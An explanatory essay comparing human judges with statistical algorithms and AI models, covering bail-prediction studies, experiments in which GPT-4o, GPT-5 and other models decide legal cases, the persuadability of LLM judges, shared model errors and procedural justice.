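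The accuracy of an automated lie detector at a border is as hard to measure as a judge's, because officials rarely learn whether the travelers they let through were lying, and volunteers in a trial do not risk being refused entry.

Borders are also a hard place to use a lie detector, because very few travelers are lying about anything serious. Suppose one in 1,000 is, and a system correctly classifies 71% of liars and 71% of honest travelers. The best video systems have been about that accurate on unfamiliar footage. Among 100,000 travelers, the system would flag 71 of the 100 liars and 28,971 honest people, so only about one flagged traveler in 400 would be lying. Extra questions for the honest people flagged might be tolerable if they took a minute, but not if officers treated the flag as evidence.

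### Comparing people and machines fairly

Text classifiers outscore people by 20 points partly because they typically learn from hundreds or thousands of labeled statements of the same kind as those in the test. The people in Bond and DePaulo's review had no such preparation. General-purpose models are also tested without labeled examples, and in the August 2026 study they did about as well as people.

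People also detect lies better when they judge only how detailed a statement is, instead of whether it is true, according to research cited by Loconte and colleagues. Software can apply a rule like this in the same way to every statement, and a pleasant face can't affect the result if the input doesn't include it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the most practical use of software may be to measure such features for a person to consider, not to decide who is lying.

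A text classifier can therefore detect lies better than an unaided observer, provided it has many reliable examples and the new statements resemble them. Its advantage comes from words, which a transcript preserves. No one has shown that people or machines can reliably judge honesty from demeanor, so a machine's failure to interpret a shaking hand is not a reason to leave lie detection to a judge.

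## Does meeting the defendant tell a judge something the data miss?

Even a judge who can't spot lies may gain private information by meeting a defendant, meaning facts that are missing from an algorithm's data. Bail hearings in the United States offer the best test of whether such information improves decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. The judge usually sees the defendant, while an algorithm has only records, such as the current charge and past arrests. By law, the judge must predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or (in most places) commit another crime. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether the defendant did either.

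*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail because the decision depends on a prediction. Sentencing would be a worse test because a sentence also has to serve aims such as deterrence and retribution, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily choose better sentences.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. His best-known example shows when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should expect him to stay at home. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

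A judge can come across the same kind of fact. An algorithm might count two missed court dates against a defendant who, as the judge learns at the hearing, was in the hospital on both days. But the professor's leg is certainly broken, and everyone knows that a broken leg tends to keep people home. A judge who thinks a defendant looks unreliable may be wrong about the defendant, and also about whether people who look that way miss court. Overriding a formula improves decisions only if enough of the exceptions judges think they have found are real.

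### The missing outcomes

When a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because they have outcomes ("labels") only for the people judges selected for release.

The problem can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who jail every young defendant with a certain gang tattoo, which the records don't mention. The young defendants they release behave well, so a researcher might conclude that young defendants are safe. An algorithm built on those data would release the ones with tattoos too.

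Researchers can get around this by comparing lenient and strict judges. In many courts, the judge who hears a case is whoever is working that shift, so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved. They can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the 90, treat those ten as jailed, and count the missed court dates among the other 80. If the strict judge's 80 missed more, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

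The comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting things that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by using only outcomes from the most lenient judges to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were accurate, so the lenient judges did not seem to have special insight.

### New York judges and a copy of themselves

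Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict that. They gave it the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but no other demographic information, and tested it on cases not used in training.

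Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. They released almost half of the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. If judges knew the risk but were reluctant to jail people, stricter judges should have started by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. All of these additional people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

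The table shows what these judges achieved compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, and what two models could have achieved by choosing which additional defendants to jail.

| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Fall in missed court dates if 6.6% more of all defendants go to jail | Additional share of defendants jailed to cut missed dates by 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6% |
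| A model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7% |
| The risk algorithm | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The model of judges' decisions provides the best evidence about what judges gain from seeing defendants. The researchers trained it to predict, from the records alone, whether a judge would jail someone, and gave it no data on who came back to court. Its predictions therefore reflected how judges usually treat a given record and left out everything else that might sway them, including the defendant's manner and clothes, the lawyers' arguments and the judge's own mood. If those things helped judges predict who would come back, the judges should have done better than the model, but they did worse.

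To test whether the copy had outperformed the judges only because it averaged the views of many of them, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate copies of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These copies also outperformed the real judges. The same pattern appeared in data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties across the country.

These results suggest that the information missing from the records made judges' decisions worse overall. Some of it may still have helped, because the comparison measures only the net effect. A judge might notice a few unusual facts that should change the prediction, but lose more accuracy by reacting to things that don't matter. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a defendant's appearance from that of the judge's mood.

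Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that if the algorithm had made every decision, New York could have had 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. These estimates are less certain because they require assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But even if everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58% of the first reduction and 44% of the second would remain.

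### What a mug shot predicts

Two of the same researchers later studied how closely jailing decisions follow a defendant's looks. Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), trained a model to predict from the mug shot alone whether a judge would jail someone. The photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. (Much of the variation is not predictable at all.)

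The researchers used defendants' photographs to predict who would be detained, then ranked the defendants by predicted likelihood. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters differed by 20.4 percentage points, while the rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race, skin color and facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, explained little of the photographs' predictive power.

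To find out what the model's predictions were based on, the researchers digitally altered mug shots to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, then asked online participants to describe the differences. Participants noticed grooming and, when the researchers held grooming constant, how full the face was. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces, and each feature made a bigger difference than whether the charge was violent.

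This model predicts judges' decisions, which may have little to do with how defendants behave. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the photograph's predictive power to mistakes by judges, though a tidy appearance could conceivably be a sign that someone will come to court. They did not prove that the face itself changes decisions, since it could be correlated with something else the judge notices. But when volunteers decided hypothetical bail cases, they were more likely to choose jail if the face had been randomly altered to look less well groomed or less heavy.

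### The judges who beat the algorithm

A few judges may spot important facts that the data miss, even if the average judge does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and can override it for any reason.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

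Lenient and strict judges release different shares of defendants, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge with an algorithm that released the 80% it rated safest. Some of those people had actually been kept in jail, so the researchers used the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores to estimate how they would have behaved if released.

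By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Across all judges, overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

Experienced judges may have done worse than chance. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The people they jailed were therefore, if anything, less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total amount of misconduct, because more people would have been free to commit it.

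The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They generally did better on fairness too, which the researchers measured as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The 10% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error running from almost no judges to about a fifth. But luck doesn't explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64).

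The better judges cannot owe much of their success to meeting defendants. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges could get much of the private information in this study without meeting the defendant, because it was in the report. The report included details that the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any signs of mental illness.

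### How the two groups differ

Angelova and colleagues could not measure precisely how well most judges performed, so they called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. Some of the judges they called high-skill may therefore also do worse than the algorithm.

Years of experience, sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not significantly predict whether a judge was high-skill. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that this link could have arisen by chance.

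High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in nearly the same way. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers also built models to imitate the judges, based on their past decisions. Low-skill judges did worse than the models of them, as the New York judges had, but high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had useful information the algorithm lacked.

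The researchers found several signs of what that might be:

- **Which facts they used.** Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it.
- **How they reacted to bad news.** Sometimes a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them. High-skill judges barely changed. Among all judges, the reaction fell mainly on non-white defendants and did not detectably reduce misconduct.
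- **What they said mattered.** In a survey of 28 of the judges, low-skill judges gave more weight to race. High-skill judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.
- **What conditions they set.** Low-skill judges more often required money bail. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

The last difference complicates the result because, if treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges may be no better than others at predicting who will misbehave, only better at helping people avoid it. That would still be a valuable skill, and it might come from knowing what a defendant needs. But an algorithm that only recommends release or detention can't be tested for it.

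### Mistakes that no hidden fact can excuse

A defender of judges can always say that some fact missing from the records justified a decision. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) devised a test that allows for this possibility.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants whose records put them in the riskiest group, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails some defendants of the same race and age in the safest group. Outcomes from more lenient judges show that at most 15% of those people would have missed court. The judge may have known a lot about these defendants that the records leave out, but that knowledge cannot have justified the choice, because jailing the first set instead of the second would have prevented more missed court dates per person jailed.

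Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York judges made mistakes of this kind. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that the figure comes from the 25 busiest judges, so it represents five people. The share rises to 32% if the test allows judges to treat defendants differently by felony charge but not by age. The other judges may also predict badly, because a judge fails the test only when the data rule out every excuse it allows.

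The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the riskiest or safest fifth, whom judges treated too much alike. The test found no mistakes for defendants between those groups. In Rambachan's simulations, letting a formula decide only the extreme cases worked at least as well as leaving them to these judges. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how harmful one considers needless detention compared with a missed court date. These results leave open whether judges know something useful about ordinary cases.

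### Are these comparisons fair to judges?

Judges may have aims besides preventing misconduct. For instance, they might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crime. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, an algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. When Angelova and colleagues weighted offenses by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. At least 74% did worse in every group when the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

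None of these checks can rule out that judges feel sympathy over something the records omit, such as a defendant's family circumstances, an example Rambachan and Ludwig give. A judge who released a parent despite a high risk of a missed court date would be showing mercy rather than making a bad prediction. However, judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct.

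Another objection is that arrest records are a biased measure of crime. If police watch some neighborhoods more closely, residents there will be arrested more often for the same behavior, and an algorithm trained on arrests will rate them as riskier. Missed court dates are less open to this objection because they don't depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Most of the New York results use missed dates, and Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only those. But the algorithms still use past arrests to make predictions.

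Judges are not racially neutral either. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the unequal effect of the release decisions themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues could also forbid their algorithm to jail more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did, with almost no increase in missed court dates. A court can impose such a limit more easily on software than on a judge.

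These algorithms are also much simpler than current AI models, which makes the judges' results look worse. The city's algorithm was little more than a points table. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with one like Kleinberg's, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. A current language model could also read the written report and use the details that gave the better judges their advantage. However, it might give too much weight to a vivid but irrelevant detail, as the low-skill judges did. None of these studies tested such a model.

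The results also may not describe today's courts, because New York changed its bail law in 2019, after the period these studies cover. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations by themselves change bail decisions, so the mid-Atlantic judges might have decided differently without a recommendation.

### Choosing who may override

If one judge in ten can improve on an algorithm, a court might let only those judges override it. The court would have to choose them by their past results, because seniority and qualifications did not predict skill.

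It takes many cases to tell whether a particular judge does better or worse than the algorithm. The 62 judges in Angelova and colleagues' study each heard about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With that many releases, chance alone can move a judge's misconduct rate by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. A court would need to follow roughly 1,700 released defendants per judge to detect a gap of that size reliably. The busiest New York judges see enough people, but many judges elsewhere do not. The court would also have to assign cases more or less at random, so that no judge looked worse because of harder cases.

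A court could instead limit when judges may override the model. Rambachan's results suggest leaving ordinary cases to judges and restricting overrides for defendants whose records put them at either extreme of predicted risk. But a strict rule would also stop a judge from overriding the model after learning that a high-risk defendant missed his earlier court dates because he was in the hospital.

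Requiring judges to name the fact behind each override would allow for such cases. The court could then combine the results of every override that cited, say, a missing telephone number, and would learn which facts are useful much sooner than which judges are skilled. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the algorithm include the facts that skilled judges use. It would then no longer take a skilled judge to notice them. Some broken legs will always be too rare to assess this way. For those, a court could ask for evidence that, unlike a judge's impression of the defendant, someone else can check, such as a hospital record.

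## Do human judges use discretion that models lack?

Most of the bail judges predicted misconduct less accurately than an algorithm did, but judging also involves choices that are not predictions. A judge may have to decide how to apply a vague rule, or whether to apply a clear one that would treat someone harshly. Lawyers call the freedom to make such choices discretion, and Chief Justice Roberts thinks machines cannot take over decisions that depend on it. Researchers have begun giving judges and AI models the same cases to test whether they differ in their use of discretion.

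### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The judges had to decide whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically toward those crimes.

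The researchers independently varied the precedent (an earlier decision) and the defendant, which produced four versions of the case. Some judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction and so supported upholding the conviction, while the others received one that did require it and so supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal question.

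*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports how 91 students at elite US law schools decided the same case. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and ran each version of it 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
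|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 4 of 10 (40%) | 91% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversing | 5 of 6 (83%) | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 7 of 7 (100%) | 92% | 96% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversing | 7 of 8 (88%) | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld 14 of 15 convictions of Vuković but only 9 of 16 convictions of Horvat. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, although law professors had predicted it would matter more than the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

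GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported doing so and 76% when the precedent supported reversal, while the choice of defendant made no statistically significant difference. Posner and Saran conclude that it applies precedent correctly, which is generous given the 76% figure. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. The precedent was also only persuasive, so neither the judges nor the model had to follow it.

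Seven of the human judges reversed Horvat's conviction, six of them against the precedent. Judges were more likely to uphold his conviction when the precedent favored him, which neither sympathy nor law explains. With so few judges in each group, some of this is probably chance.

A larger study, Spamann's *Judges in the Lab* (2021), supports the main finding. In it, 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. The judges also set a prison sentence after seeing a randomly assigned short, medium or long sentence as a reference point. That arbitrary figure also seemed to matter more than the precedent. Compassion might explain why a judge favors a repentant defendant, but not why a random number would matter.

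### A car accident and a cap on damages

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran used an ordinary lawsuit for their second study, one that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had already tested on 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

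Which state's law applies to an accident case depends on where the judge sits. A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Lawyers call this a rule, because it leaves little to weigh. A judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a standard, because the judge has to weigh several connections. Every version of Klerman and Spamann's case involved two friends who lived in either Kansas or Nebraska and an accident in the other state. Klerman and Spamann took the standard to point to the state where the friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

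Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran the eight versions 25 times each with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. It chose the legally correct state all 200 times, whereas the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges' results varied widely between versions:

| Where the judge sits | What the law required | Judges who followed it, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges who followed it, sympathetic defendant |
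|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 18% | 33% |

The versions averaged fewer than eight judges each, so the individual percentages are unreliable. Overall, sympathy for one friend or the other had no statistically significant effect. But the judges seem to have disliked the cap, since the law required it in 46% of their cases and they applied it in 31%.

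The judges' score of 52% probably makes them look worse than they were. As Posner and Saran point out, South Dakota's standard also tells judges to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, so the friends' shared home state may not be the only correct answer. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the accident, the car rental and all the plaintiff's medical treatment took place there, which is a respectable legal argument. Other judges made simple mistakes, such as misidentifying the state where the plaintiff lived. The judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks.

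That defense doesn't work in Wyoming, where the rule allows only one answer. Two-thirds of the judges there who should have applied the cap to a sympathetic plaintiff did not. They either misread the case or decided that applying the rule would be unjust.

### Error or justice?

Someone who thinks judges should only apply the law will see these departures as errors that treat people unequally. If the law does not require specific direction for aiding a war crime, it does not require it for a likable officer either, and Vuković could fairly complain that a judge would have freed him if he had been more likable.

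In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a law as written, ought to welcome AI judges. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model applies them. People could ask the model in advance whether something they planned to do was legal, and have a certainty that a human judge who might later make an exception cannot offer.

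Legal realists, by contrast, hold that judges have always decided partly on moral and practical grounds and that the law is better for it. Justice William Brennan, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called sensitivity to one's passionate responses "not only an inevitable but a desirable part" of judging.

Such departures can serve different purposes. A judge who shows mercy gives a guilty person less than the deserved punishment, without suggesting that the rule is wrong. A judge who applies equity corrects a rule whose general wording produces an unfair result in a case its makers did not foresee. Judges may also change how they apply a rule to everyone because it no longer suits the society it governs.

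Mercy is a poor defense of what the judges did for Horvat, because the law makes room for mercy at sentencing and these judges were deciding what counts as a crime. The judges who avoided the damages cap have a better defense, which is that they were adapting the law. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. Supreme courts in 14 states have rejected such caps. But the Kansas court gave a reason that anyone could examine, that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. Most of the judges in the experiment did not mention how the cap would affect the plaintiff, so a higher court reading their opinions could not have known that this effect mattered to them.

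In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court in Missouri, responded to an early version of the GPT-4o study. She said that bankruptcy judges have "some limited ability to 'do equity'", but that if the law compelled her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might then add a footnote saying she disliked the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers that a ruling could hurt them later and suggests that they settle. Norton thus uses her discretion mostly to criticize a rule openly or encourage the parties to settle, rather than to depart from the rule. A model that only produces verdicts does none of this, although nothing in these experiments suggests that a model couldn't write such a footnote.

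Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided much as law students did, and few people would want students as judges. But this assumes that experience teaches judges when to depart from the law, which is the point in dispute. Students may be worse judges for other reasons and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likable.

### How to tell discretion from bias

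The war-crimes experiment cannot show why the judges favored Horvat, because he and Vuković differed in several ways. The judges might have responded to Horvat's work for reconciliation, which some people would consider a good reason for leniency, or to his being a Croat rather than a Serb, which does not justify leniency. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same record of remorse to defendants of different nationalities. If judges are exercising justified discretion, they should show the same leniency to both.

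*'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* reports a test of whether political outlook affected how 253 sitting judges ruled. In one version of a case, a police officer told an abortion clinic that a job applicant belonged to a group opposed to abortion. In the other, the officer told an anti-abortion center that an applicant belonged to a group supporting abortion rights. According to Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*, judges with opposing outlooks reached similar results in cases that divided the public. Law students were nearly as biased as the public. Professional training and experience seem to help judges set politics aside, at least when interpreting a law.

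*Heart Versus Head* (2015) describes experiments suggesting that sitting judges cannot fully put aside their feelings about the people in front of them. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a 2017 review of research on judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges rule more favorably for more sympathetic litigants, and that the demographic characteristics of both judges and litigants affect decisions.

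Two other tests could help show whether a departure from the rule is justified. Other judges who read the same file without knowing the first result should often make the same departure, and the judge should be willing to state the reason openly. The judges who reversed Horvat's conviction fail the second test, because none of them wrote that his character influenced the decision.

### Telling a model to weigh sympathy

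Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge. In one, they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too. The model typically acknowledged Horvat's good works and then dismissed them, and the choice of defendant still made no significant difference. The instruction did make the model less faithful to the law, because precedent no longer affected its decisions.

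The researchers also gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether to convict trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction on moral or practical grounds, two would uphold it and one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers told it to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When deciding as a legal realist, it gave policy reasons why the existing law was good.

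Sympathy for the defendant had a measurable effect with only one approach, and that effect was the opposite of leniency. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar would, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic.

Newer models have not behaved consistently either. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent regardless of sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one setting and neutral at another. In the car-accident case, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, even after the researchers told it to consider sympathy directly.

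These results do not show that models cannot exercise discretion. In both cases the law made sympathy irrelevant, so a model that ignored it may have been right. A fairer test would use decisions such as sentencing, where the law requires the judge to weigh hardship or fairness, and check whether the model weighed them sensibly.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a model would be an undesirable judge even if it perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts. On this view, a judge should reach a decision for the right reasons. The objection has some merit, but the experiments weaken it as an argument for human judges, because the judges' written reasons left out something that apparently influenced them.

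### Remorse

Roberts gave sincere remorse as the example of what a human judge can perceive. Horvat regretted the violence, which was one of the things that set him apart from Vuković, but the judges never saw or heard him. If his regret helped make them lenient, it did so through a statement in a file, which GPT-4o also read. Posner and Saran also told the model to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret. The results did not differ significantly from those of the instruction to consider sympathy, which had not made the model significantly more lenient toward Horvat than toward Vuković.

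Regret after a crime is weak evidence of whether someone intended it. A judge might still have had a legal reason to consider Horvat's regret, since someone who is sorry may be less likely to have intended the crime, but no judge gave that reason.

None of this measures whether judges can tell real remorse from fake. Neither do the lie detection experiments, which mostly tested statements about facts, opinions or feelings toward other people. But those experiments give little reason to be confident that judges can, especially since defendants usually have time before sentencing to prepare what they will say.

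Conduct over time is better evidence of remorse than sweating is. Horvat, for example, joined a reconciliation commission after the war. Anyone can check whether a defendant has repaid a victim, completed treatment or admitted guilt before the evidence made denial pointless. Defendants can do these things for strategic reasons too, but they take more effort than an apology. A judge who relies on such acts is judging remorse from a record, so the case for using a human judge must rest on how well the human weighs that record.

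### AI judges and skilled advocates

GPT-5 performed perfectly in the car-accident case, where the researchers had defined one answer as correct. Models look less reliable on questions that divide experts, where a judge has the most discretion.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. They took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. In about 24,000 trials, they gave AI judges, using 20 models or settings, the facts and one argument for each side. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so having the better case could not explain why an advocate kept winning.

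The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the AI judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. A better argument should sometimes win, but if an AI judge sides with the better advocate nine times in ten, the party who can afford that advocate has a large advantage.

The effect of argument order is harder to excuse. In a follow-up using the strongest and weakest advocates, swapping the order changed the winner in 11% of trials for the steadiest AI judge and 58% for the least steady. Some small models that had seemed hard to persuade were simply bad at comparing arguments. When given only the arguments against their initial position, most of them switched in at least 70% of trials, compared with 7% to 19% for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Using the small models would therefore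 be especially risky in hearings where one party is absent or silent.

The AI judges' ratings may also have depended on things that lawyers do not value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both ranked GPT-5.1 first among the advocates. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently rated it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so their judgments are not a firm human benchmark.

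These results also don't show that human judges are harder to sway. Suttle (2026) says in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows how persuadable human judges would be in similar situations, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Researchers could give sitting judges the same 15 cases and arguments, again assigning the advocates at random. The advantage of hiring a better advocate is a known problem with AI judges, but nobody has yet measured it with human judges.

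### One model's mistake and many judges' mistakes

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, was correct in 50% of the car-accident cases, almost the same as the judges' 52%. But it was right in every case under South Dakota's standard and wrong in every case under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have decided every such case wrongly, while human judges there would have decided many of them correctly.

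A model repeats a mistake like this because every copy has the same learned parameters. If it has learned a legal rule incorrectly, every party whose case depends on the correct rule will lose for the same reason. Some of a model's errors are random, because its answer to the same question can vary between runs. Asking it several times can reduce those errors but cannot correct one that appears in every run.

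Courts partly protect themselves from individual mistakes by having several judges hear a case or letting the loser appeal to different ones. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if three copies of a model are wrong in the same 10% of cases, a majority vote will still be wrong 10% of the time, and an appeal to a fourth copy will not help.

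Human errors are not fully independent either. Many of the 61 judges seem to have shared an aversion to the damages cap, and judges can pick up bias from one another. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (Yoresh and Zou, 2026) found that after working with biased colleagues, judges acquitted defendants of other religions less often, by 3.2 percentage points, and that the effect lasted more than a year.

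A shared error is also easier to find and fix. A few dozen test cases would have exposed GPT-4.1's mistake before any court used the model, and its developer could then have corrected every copy at once, which is impossible with 61 judges. A court could also compare models from different developers, since Gemini 3 Pro got every case right where GPT-4.1 failed. But this would miss any error the models shared, and Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, both from Meta, avoided the damages cap much as the human judges did.

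## What does a human decision give the person being judged?

Someone who loses a case may care how the court reached its decision as well as whether the decision was right. Psychologists call the fairness of the process procedural justice. People who think a process was fair are more likely to accept the result and the court's authority, even when they lose. People also obey the law partly because they consider it fair, so a court that replaced its judges with AI models might lose some public cooperation even if the models decided well.

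*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) identifies voice and justification as two parts of a fair process that matter especially for AI. Voice is the chance to tell your side. People value it even when it has little effect on the result, because it treats them as members of the community, but they have to feel that someone listened. Justification is an explanation of the decision. People who lose want one, and they accept specific explanations more readily than vague ones.

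### The experiments on robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments to measure the human-AI fairness gap that Chief Justice Roberts mentioned. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

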